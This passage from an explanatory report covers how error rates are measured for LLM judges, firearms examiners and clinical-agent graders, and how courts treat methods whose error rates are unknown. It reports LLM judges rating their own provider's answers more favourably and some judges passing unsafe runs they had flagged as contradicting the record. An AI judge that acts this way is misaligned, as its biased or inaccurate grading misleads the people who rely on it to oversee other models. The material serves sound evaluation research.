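Fiedler's MMLU-Pro experiment also tests this condition. In that experiment, Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's reasoning without seeing its final answers. The experiment also included a second model of similar ability, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* treats Qwen as an established model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new model without them, so Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers.

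The last three columns give Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points, so a negative number puts Qwen ahead.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True lead | Raw lead | Corrected lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
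| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the corrected scores put it 22 or 33 points behind, with intervals far from zero. The raw scores already ranked the other model higher, and the correction made its lead about twice as large or more.

Most of the error in the corrected score came from a difference in sensitivity. In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3's raw score was 69.9%. Subtracting the 60.5% false positive rate measured on Qwen and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 gave an estimated accuracy of about 25%, while Gemma 3's true accuracy was 77%.

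The judges' measured errors may come partly from a mismatch between their prompt and the answer key. The prompt asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the key marks only the final choice. If Gemma 3 often picked the right option after insufficient reasoning, a judge could assess the reasoning correctly and still be marked wrong. The evaluator's corrected score would be just as misleading whether the errors came from the judges or from this mismatch.

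Tuned PPI, which needs labels from both models, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology. But it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

### What the difference in J can miss

Fiedler proposes checking the difference between a judge's J on one model and its J on the other. This check works in biology, where J was lower on Gemma 3 by 0.29 with one judge and 0.35 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

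In maths both intervals included zero, so the check found no clear problem. Yet the corrected scores confidently put Qwen 9 or 6 points ahead when the models were practically tied. Even with about 430 labelled questions, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −0.25 to 0.02, too wide to rule out a difference that matters. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

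J also adds sensitivity and specificity, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. In Fiedler's results for engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma 3 (0.64) than on Qwen (0.80), but its sensitivity was slightly higher, so the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma 3's corrected lead was 20.8 points, but its true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should compare the two rates separately as well as their sum.

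The check also greatly reduces the labeling saved by reusing an error rate, because evaluators need labeled outputs from every model they want to compare. Reuse is safer once several models have passed the check, but a new model may still write in a way that none of the earlier ones did.

### How large the error can get

Ameur and colleagues derived how far a corrected score will be from the truth when the error rates come from elsewhere. They write about agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but the formula holds for any graded output:

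bias = [θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)] ÷ J₀

Here θ is the agent's true success rate, and s and t are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that agent's work. s₀ and t₀ are the same rates in the calibration set, and J₀ is the value of J calculated from them. If the judge misses a larger share of this agent's successes than it did in the calibration set, the corrected score is too low. If it passes a larger share of the agent's failures, the score is too high. These two errors can cancel, and dividing by J₀ magnifies any error that remains.

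Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 in the calibration set, which gives a J of 0.7. One agent tends to take many steps, and on its long runs the judge's sensitivity is only 0.55, while its specificity is still 0.85. If the agent truly succeeds 60% of the time, the judge passes 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 39% of its runs. The corrected score is (0.39 − 0.15) ÷ 0.7, or about 34%, which is 26 points too low. The formula gives the same error, 0.6 × (−0.30) ÷ 0.7. The raw score was only 21 points too low, so the correction increased the error.

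A second agent with a true success rate of 40% and short runs would get a corrected score of 40% and rank above the first. The order of two agents reverses whenever their biases differ by more than their true success rates do. Hiding the agents' names from the judge doesn't prevent this, because the runs still differ.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority can widen the gap in its accuracy between short and long runs. Suppose the judge recognises a successful short run 85% of the time and a successful long one 40% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each run changes those figures to about 94% and 35%.

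Some evidence suggests that differences this large occur in practice. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs in which agents built on four models tried to complete tasks on websites. Two annotators agreed about success on 89.3% of the runs that both labelled. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of these data that split the runs by length and measured the sensitivity of three judges:

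| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Long runs and runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

When the analysts corrected each agent's score with error rates from the other three agents, the results ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues caution that they did not rerun this analysis and that it doesn't show that length alone lowers sensitivity. Long runs may come from harder tasks, and they probably include fewer successes, which would make their figures less precise.

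Ameur and colleagues then built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents and corrected the scores using the judge's exact average error rates. The corrected scores were still wrong by 16.8 points on average and by up to 24.5. The 95% intervals contained the true score 1.6% of the time, and the corrected scores never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. More calibration labels would not have helped, since the rates were already exact. These results show that using a borrowed error rate can produce large errors, but the simulation was designed around this problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real evaluations.

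One possible fix is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of run. Ameur and colleagues tried this, dividing runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's runs were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, the share rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

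### Judges and models from the same provider

A judge's error rate can depend on which model wrote an answer, as well as on the answer's style. If a judge favours models from its own provider, an error rate measured on other providers' models will be too low or too high for its own provider's models. This bias is hard to measure because the answers the judge prefers may actually be better.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers from the same four families. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its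 own judge than from the other three. Adjusting for people's views of which answer was better did not reduce the effect.

Newer models show a similar bias in medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models to answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was nearly three places. Revealing the models' names slightly weakened the effect, so the judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style.

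The bias also depended on the form of the verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Evidence of bias in rankings therefore doesn't show that a judge will be lenient when it marks answers pass or fail. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' ratings, so their results don't show which judges' rankings were closer to expert opinion.

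*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) shows how such a bias can change a safety result. Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would mention that information was missing. Four models replied, and each then judged all the replies. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies overconfident and came second. The other three judges rated 30% of its replies overconfident, which put it third, close to last.

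Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge across all models' replies. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 favoured its own replies by about ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant on its own. Across all four providers, the association had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest the test could give, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models.

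Two independent clinicians also rated 50 of the replies. The stricter one found that 52% handled the missing information appropriately, and the other found that 70% did. The four judges' figures ranged from 66% to 84%. All were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both clinicians. Of the replies that all four judges approved, the stricter clinician approved 74%.

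Other studies have found no such bias in some models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that, after adjusting for quality, GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested its judges for family preference and found none. In Fiedler's biology test, Google's Gemma 4 failed a quarter of the correct answers from Gemma 3, also a Google model, but under 3% of Qwen's. Evaluators therefore can't apply a fixed correction when the judge and the system it grades share a developer, and have to measure the effect for their own judge.

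Excluding judges from a model's own provider removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it creates the smaller problem that models face different panels, some stricter than others. Afrasyab therefore treats the scores from these panels as a test of how much the ranking depends on the judge, not as a corrected ranking.

### When the judge changes

An error rate can also go out of date when the provider updates the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a different assessment of each. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

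When the new version replaced the old one, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% also dropped out of it. Some would have dropped out anyway, because the same version gives different scores on a second run, but the updates added 12 to 35 percentage points to the turnover. Raising or lowering all the new scores by a fixed amount can restore the old average but not the old order.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of human judgements and found no reliable gain from one release to the next.

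Updating an error rate for a new judge takes much less work than extending it to a new model, because evaluators only have to run the new judge on the answers already labelled. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 calls to the judge on a fixed set of items before switching judges. If the new judge no longer separates good items from bad ones, evaluators should not use it. If it ranks the items differently, they should regrade everything. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, they can adjust the scores.

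Providers sometimes change the model behind an LLM judge without announcing it. An evaluator who sees scores fall then can't tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) solves this by mixing a fixed set of human-labelled items into what the judge scores. Changes to the product can't affect those items, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. The method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro.

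A fixed set of items can miss a drop in a judge's agreement with people, though. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this agreement can fall when the cases being graded change, even if the judge doesn't. The judge would still do as well as before on the fixed items, so only labels on current cases can reveal the problem.

### Auditing the evaluation itself

The most dependable remedy is to stop borrowing error rates. In a random audit, evaluators draw some of the runs from the evaluation they want to report, with probabilities they set themselves, and experts label those runs. Ameur and colleagues recommend this as the default when there is any budget for human labels. They use the judge's verdict and the features of each run to predict whether it succeeded, then correct the predictions with the audit:

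score = average over all runs of [prediction + correction]

For a run that experts labelled, the correction is (expert label − prediction) ÷ (probability that the run was chosen for labelling). For a run they did not label, it is zero. When every run is equally likely to be chosen, this is a form of prediction-powered inference (PPI).

A poor judge makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it, as a single badly judged run shows. Suppose a run failed, so its true value is 0, but the judge's verdict leads to a prediction of 0.9. The run has a 10% chance of an audit. If it isn't audited, it contributes 0.9. If it is, an expert labels it and it contributes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) ÷ 0.1, or −8.1. The average contribution is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1, which is 0. The average equals the true value whatever the prediction was.

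The guarantee comes from choosing runs for audit at random. It holds only if every run has a known, nonzero chance of being audited and evaluators predict each run's outcome without using that run's own label. There is no guarantee if the auditor picks runs that look interesting or if the experts are wrong.

On the four-agent benchmark, the audited scores were off by about two points on average, with no clear bias, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time. In the test with 48 kinds of run, labelling a random 12% of the new agent's runs also gave an average error of about two points, compared with 7.7 for the correction that used 4,800 borrowed labels. In another simulation, directing more audits to the uncertain runs helped little. Auditing all runs at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% above the best possible.

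Precision depends mainly on the number of labels, so the 12% figure is less informative than it sounds. If an agent completes 1,000 runs and succeeds on half, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, auditing 12% means collecting 120 labels. Combining them with the judge's scores gives a margin of about ±7 points, compared with ±9 from the labels alone. Each agent needs its own audit, so ten agents would need 1,200 labels. An evaluator who can't collect that many can audit fewer agents or accept wider intervals. Using error rates measured on another system gives narrower intervals, but they may be centered on the wrong value.

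### Checking results as they come in

Evaluators often check an audit before it is finished and stop when the interval seems decisive. An ordinary 95% interval isn't designed for this. It has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned look, and each further look is another chance to miss. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 runs. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. Li found a similar problem with a common method of monitoring judges, which repeats a standard test after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

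One way to build intervals that remain valid at every look is through betting. For each possible success rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit and bets against that rate as the labels arrive. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval consists of all the rates against which the gambler hasn't yet reached 20 units. Because the 1 in 20 limit covers the whole sequence of bets, evaluators can look whenever they like and stop for any reason. In 99.5% of the same 200 simulated audits, these intervals contained the true rate at every look.

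The final interval is wider than an ordinary one, so an evaluator who will look at the results only once should use an ordinary interval. The guarantee also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout and that its tasks are drawn independently.

### Ranges and sets of possible ranks

Sometimes evaluators can't audit at all, and the borrowed labels don't cover everything the new agent does. If they have no labelled long runs, they don't know how the judge performs on them, so any single success rate depends on a guess. They can report a range instead. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the labels cover 80% of an agent's runs, and successes among those runs make up 44.5% of the total. The other 20% could all be failures or all successes, so the true rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge did as well on the long runs as on the short ones gave an estimate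 of 43.1%, which is outside the range.

Ranges like this carry over to leaderboards. An agent's best possible rank is one plus the number of agents that are certainly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of agents minus the number that are certainly worse. Suppose four agents have these intervals, and all four hold together with 95% confidence:

| Agent | Success rate | Possible ranks |
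|---|---|---|
| A | 58–66% | 1–2 |
| B | 52–60% | 1–3 |
| C | 50–56% | 2–3 |
| D | 35–42% | 4 |

A leaderboard sorted by the midpoints would put A first, B second and C third. The data rule out C as the best agent but don't rule out B. Ameur and colleagues simulated evaluations in which each agent's true rate was slightly off the middle of its range. Rankings by midpoint never matched the true order in 1,000 attempts, but the sets of possible ranks always contained the true order.

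The intervals also have to reflect how the tasks were chosen. Coding benchmarks often take several tasks from one software project, and an agent that can handle the project tends to do well on all of them. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 projects with ten tasks each. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, and treating each project as a unit cut that to 3.5%.

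## Inconclusive answers, volunteer examiners and tests known to be tests

An error rate depends on how testers count inconclusive answers, even when they measure it on the right graders and the right material. In the largest tests, firearms examiners called between a third and two thirds of the pairs from different guns inconclusive. The same test can give a false positive rate of about 1% or about 50%, depending on how researchers count those answers.

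### Three large tests of firearms examiners

Firearms examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases, the metal shells that a gun ejects. On the scale that most North American laboratories use, they report an identification (the same gun fired both items), an elimination (different guns did) or one of three grades of inconclusive (leaning towards a match, leaning away from one, or neither).

The one firearms study that PCAST found suitable came from the Ames Laboratory in Iowa. For *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) sent volunteer examiners cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols. Each volunteer received 15 sets, each with three cases from one gun and a fourth to compare with them. In ten of the sets, the fourth case came from a different gun. Of the 284 examiners who enrolled, 218 returned answers.

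The second Ames study, run for the FBI, covered bullets as well as cartridge cases. According to *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, the researchers made it deliberately hard by choosing guns likely to leave similar or ambiguous marks, many of them made one after another, and steel ammunition, which takes marks less well than brass.

Psychologists ran the third study. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, used two models of pistol that had already been in circulation, and 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons. These are the results for items from different guns:

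| Study | Examiners | Comparisons | Called a match | Inconclusive | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Ames study | 218 | 2,178 | 22 | 735 | 1,421 |
| Second Ames study, bullets | 173 | 2,842 | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |
| Second Ames study, cartridge cases | 173 | 2,835 | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 |
| Guyll and colleagues | 228 | 900 | 5 | 323 | 572 |

False matches were rare in all three studies, and five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches in the first. Examiners also reached a conclusion much more often when the items came from the same gun. In the first study, they answered "inconclusive" for only 11 of 1,090 such sets.

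Poor marks can't explain most of the inconclusive answers in the first study. Examiners considered only 2.3% of the reference cases too poorly marked to use, yet they answered inconclusive for 34% of the different-gun sets. Habit and laboratory rules probably explain much more. Of the 218 examiners, 96 never answered inconclusive for a different-gun set, while 45 gave that answer for all ten. Some laboratories don't let examiners eliminate a gun from fine marks alone, so their examiners have to answer inconclusive however different the marks look.

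### Three ways to count

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different guns. They wrongly call 10 a match, answer inconclusive for 490 and eliminate 500. The false positive rate could be any of three numbers, and the same is true of the real studies:

| Inconclusive answers count as | Worked example | First Ames study | Second Ames, bullets | Second Ames, cartridge cases | Guyll and colleagues |
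|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Neither (dropped) | 10 ÷ 510 = 2% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 35% | 66% | 51% | 36% |

Both Ames teams used the first method. They argue that an examiner who can't see enough detail should say so rather than guess. An inconclusive answer makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so it can't be false. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero.

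PCAST dropped inconclusive answers, as it did for fingerprints. A dissenting judge, Steven Gould, defended this method by arguing that a court needs to know how reliable examiners' definite answers are (Kaye, 2023, *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony*). But dropping inconclusive answers hides how often a method fails to produce a definite one. As Guyll and colleagues point out, a technique that identified one same-gun pair in 100 and was inconclusive on the other 99 would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

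The law professor David Faigman, who testified for the defence in the Maryland case, would count inconclusive answers as wrong. He compares the study to a true-or-false exam, in which "I don't know" earns no marks, because the researchers know which gun fired each bullet. *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed* (Faigman, 2022) uses this method to get the 35% for the first Ames study. That figure is easy to misread because it combines the 1% of comparisons in which examiners would have linked an innocent person's gun to the crime with the 34% in which they failed to clear it. Kaye prefers to call such a failure a "missed signal".

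A compromise is to count an inconclusive answer as wrong only if the marks were good enough for a decision. Someone then has to decide which marks were good enough, and a panel of experts can be wrong too. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* cites a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

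The best method depends on what the reader wants to know. To weigh a reported match, a juror needs the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, with inconclusive answers counted in both totals. For bullets in the second Ames study, examiners identified 76.6% of the same-gun sets and 0.7% of the different-gun sets, so they were about 109 times as likely to report a match when the bullets came from the same gun. Dropping the inconclusive answers from both totals would reduce this ratio to 47. The first method therefore gives the right false positive rate for this purpose. Someone who wants to know how often an examiner would clear an innocent person's gun needs the share of different-gun sets that examiners correctly excluded, which was only 34% for those bullets.

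An inconclusive answer is also evidence, which a court ignores if it treats the answer as neutral. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners were about 5.6 times as likely to give one when the guns were different. Such an answer therefore favours the defendant, and they want prosecutors to disclose it. Cramer (2023), in *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, reports the same pattern in a separate analysis.

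Statisticians have criticised other conclusions in the third study. Rosenblum, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on Guyll et al. (2023)*, say that a serious statistical error greatly inflates its claims about what a match proves. One weak point is the study's suggestion that a juror who has withheld judgement can start from even odds. With even odds, the study's weight of 177 for a match implies a probability above 99% that the gun fired the cartridge. If 1,000 guns were equally likely to have fired it, the same match would imply a probability of only about 15%.

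### The same bullets a second time

The second Ames study also tested whether examiners repeat their own answers. The researchers sent some sets back to the same examiner months later without saying so, and 105 examiners stayed in the study long enough to be included. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, give these figures for bullets:

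| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Same examiner gives the same answer | 79.0% | 64.7% |
| The same, with the three inconclusive grades merged | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Two examiners give the same answer | 67.8% | 30.9% |
| The same, with the three inconclusive grades merged | 72.4% | 54.6% |

The FBI's researchers and their critics disagree about what such results show. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, note that agreement was higher than chance, and call examiners' decisions "reliable and trustworthy" in the sense that examiners seldom declare a match between items from different guns. Dorfman and Valliant reply that doing better than chance is a very low standard. Calculated from the pooled counts, agreement by chance alone would be about 28% on the different-gun bullets.

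The detailed counts support part of each view. Examiners looked twice at 1,855 sets of bullets fired from different guns. They called 26 sets a match at least once, but only two both times. False matches were therefore rare and usually occurred on only one of the two looks. But whether an examiner eliminates a gun or answers inconclusive seems to depend partly on the day and even more on which examiner gets the case. If researchers reran a study that drops inconclusive answers, they would drop a different set of comparisons.

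### Volunteers, missing answers and clean bullets

In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 validation studies and concluded that serious flaws made the studies invalid. They criticised the studies for how they treated inconclusive answers, and for relying on volunteers, ignoring missing answers and using items that don't represent those in real cases.

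Volunteers may be better or more confident than the average examiner. In *More unjustified inferences from limited data in Guyll et al. (2023)*, Gutierrez (2024) objects that the examiners in the third study were a convenience sample and don't represent the profession, where many lack certification or work in unaccredited laboratories.

Missing answers can have a large effect on the error rate when errors are rare. In the second Ames study, 250 examiners received packets and 77 of them never returned the first one. The 173 who did had a false positive rate of 0.7% for bullets. Nobody knows whether the other 77 would have done worse, but if they had wrongly matched 5% of the different-gun bullets, the rate for everyone would have been about 2%, nearly three times the published figure.

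The FBI's researchers reply that there is no evidence that volunteers perform better than other examiners. They compared examiners who left the study partway with those who stayed and found no significant difference in accuracy. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison could include only people who had returned some answers. They also argue that the study was in some ways harder than casework, since the items were difficult and no colleague checked the results. An article in Scientific American makes a similar defence and adds that the psychologists who ran the third study had no stake in the outcome.

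The results also depend on which guns a study uses. In the third study, examiners identified 99% of the same-gun cartridge cases from HiPoint pistols but only 87% of those from Berettas, which leave fewer marks. A study that used only one of these models would have given a poor estimate for the other. The condition of the bullets can also differ from casework, because test bullets are usually recovered undamaged from a tank, while bullets from real shootings can hit bone or walls. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) found that no earlier study had measured examiners' accuracy on damaged bullets, and included some in its own test.

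Examiners identified 77% of the same-gun bullets and wrongly matched 0.7% of the others, which shows some ability to tell guns apart. "Invalid" is therefore too strong if it means that the studies show nothing. But the studies can't establish that the false positive rate in casework is near 1%. Cuellar said in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* that the true rate is unknown, and that she doesn't claim it is as high as 50%.

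### Tests that look like casework

The examiners in all these studies knew they were being tested. In December 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, began adding mock cases to its examiners' ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of these cases, completed by June 2021. The laboratory found no unsatisfactory results among 570 determinations. However, examiners answered inconclusive in 40.3% of the comparisons for which the right answer was an identification or an elimination, so that result depends on counting those answers as satisfactory.

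Three of the 11 examiners recognised mock samples as tests at some point. According to Undark, one examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the case. Examiners who spotted a test won a gift card, and those who wrongly suspected that a real case was a test owed the director a dollar. In 2025, the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including some of the laboratory's staff, found that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer inconclusive when they recognised a test than when they did not.

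If other examiners behave the same way, tests that examiners know are tests could understate the error rate in casework. In the worked example, examiners answered inconclusive on 490 of the 1,000 different-gun comparisons. Suppose that in real cases they would decide half of those 490 and wrongly declare a match in a tenth of the ones they decide. That would add about 25 false matches and raise the false positive rate from 1% to 3.5%.

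But eleven examiners in one laboratory are weak evidence for this. Nobody chose at random which tests the examiners would recognise, so the difference could come from the items or from the three examiners who recognised them. Peter Stout, the laboratory's director and one of the paper's authors, told Undark that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners he estimates work in the United States. Guyll said several problems prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, complained that the paper quoted his testimony without important context, and that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The journal's editor said the journal had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper, which is another reason to treat the 43.5% cautiously.

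Critics also compare tests with examiners' own accounts of their work. Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), in *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, asked 79 examiners about their cases, and the median examiner reported answering inconclusive 20% of the time. Examiners in the second Ames study answered inconclusive on 51% of bullet comparisons. Much of this gap could come from a different mix of items. In two thirds of the test sets, the bullets being compared came from different guns, and examiners find such sets harder to decide. If four fifths of real comparisons involve the same gun, the Ames examiners' rates would give about 30% inconclusive answers in casework.

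Examiners sometimes do poorly even when they know they are being tested. In 2023, a commercial proficiency test asked 280 examiners whether a particular gun had fired any of four bullets. The gun had fired none of them, and one was easy to eliminate. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that 19% of the answers for the other three were false matches and 48% were inconclusive. The testing company scored "inconclusive" as correct, partly because it was the most common answer. Excluding the inconclusive answers would raise the false positive rate from 19% to 37%.

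The examiners' professional association investigated and found that some examiners had assumed at least one bullet must match. One mistakenly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, and gave the nearest definite answer instead. The test kits also varied. One laboratory bought two and judged that only the first kit's bullets had enough marks for a decision. The 19% shows how much the error rate can change with the material and with what examiners expect, but for the same reasons it is no better an estimate of errors in casework than the 1% from the Ames studies.

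### Missing verdicts from LLM judges

An LLM judge can also fail to decide, by calling a tie, refusing to grade an answer or returning text that a program can't read. Evaluators then face the same three choices, and GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench could be either 85% or 66% depending on which they made.

Even a small share of missing verdicts can change which judge looks better. *SciIntBench* found Claude Opus 4.7 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 only after leaving out Claude's unreadable verdicts, about 4.5% of the total. If the labelled sample had the same share of unreadable verdicts and they counted as wrong, Claude's agreement with the human majority would fall from 91.5% to about 87%. GPT-5.5 would then be ahead, provided it had few missing verdicts itself.

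Evaluators should therefore publish the number of missing verdicts separately for good and bad answers, as the firearms studies do for same-gun and different-gun pairs. Otherwise, a judge that refuses to grade many of the harmful responses could make a model look safer than it is.

### Planted faults

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026), Ghafouri tested judges by adding mistakes to correct work from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which AI agents look up results and order treatment in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct runs and planted one error in each copy. The eight types of error included acting on the wrong patient's record, changing a dose by a factor of ten and skipping a required laboratory check.

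Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. They also judged 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, which tested whether they were reacting to any change rather than to faults. The main measure was Youden's J, here the rate at which a judge flagged faulty runs minus the rate at which it flagged their correct originals.

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and were no more likely to flag the faulty ones. A report that gave only the share of faults they caught would have made them look moderately useful. When they saw the whole run, including the record system's responses, they caught 84% of the faults on average and flagged about 6% of the correct runs. Individual judges made very different trade-offs. With the same information, gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the faults and flagged 14% of the correct runs,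 while gpt-oss 20B caught 71% and flagged 1%.

The judges were worst at catching values that an agent had misreported from the patient's record, detecting only 49% of these faults. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for ruling a run safe. In nine of them, the judge had noted that the value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, failed to flag four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which no other judge missed.

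MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Ghafouri also wrote a stricter rule-based checker, which together with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of all the faults. This test couldn't show whether the checker raises false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct runs.

Planted faults, like test bullets, may differ from real ones. Ghafouri's tasks were short, each faulty run had a single error, and the 84% is an average over a mix of errors that Ghafouri chose. The judges caught about 90% of the faults other than misreported values. If misreported values made up half of an agent's real errors, the same judges would catch only about 70% of them overall. If evaluators publish the detection rate for each type of fault, readers can recalculate the average for the errors their own agents make.

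## How courts have treated subjective methods without established error rates

When prosecutors want a jury to hear testimony that a bullet came from the defendant's gun, the judge usually can't wait for better studies and has to decide whether to allow it based on the evidence the two sides bring. American law doesn't require a measured error rate, and judges who looked at much the same firearms studies have reached opposite decisions.

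### What the law requires

For most of the twentieth century, American judges asked whether experts in the relevant field accepted a method. The test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The *Frye* test doesn't require an error rate, and its result depends on whose acceptance counts. PCAST gave little weight to bitemark examiners' defense of bitemark analysis.

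The Supreme Court replaced this test in the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a lawsuit over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The Court told judges to check for themselves that scientific testimony is reliable, and suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, peer review, the standards that govern its use, and its acceptance in the field. The list is open-ended and no item is mandatory, so a judge can admit a method with an unknown error rate or exclude one with a low rate.

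In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert inspected a burst tyre and blamed a defect. The Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of expert testimony even when it rests on technical knowledge or experience rather than science. But the National Academies point out that the Court has never directly said which factors apply to non-scientific technical methods.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains these requirements. Some judges weakened them in practice by treating doubts about an expert as a question of "weight", which the jury decides, instead of "admissibility", which the judge decides. In 2022, for example, a Florida judge found a fingerprint witness only "barely" qualified and held that objections to the witness's expertise were a question of weight.

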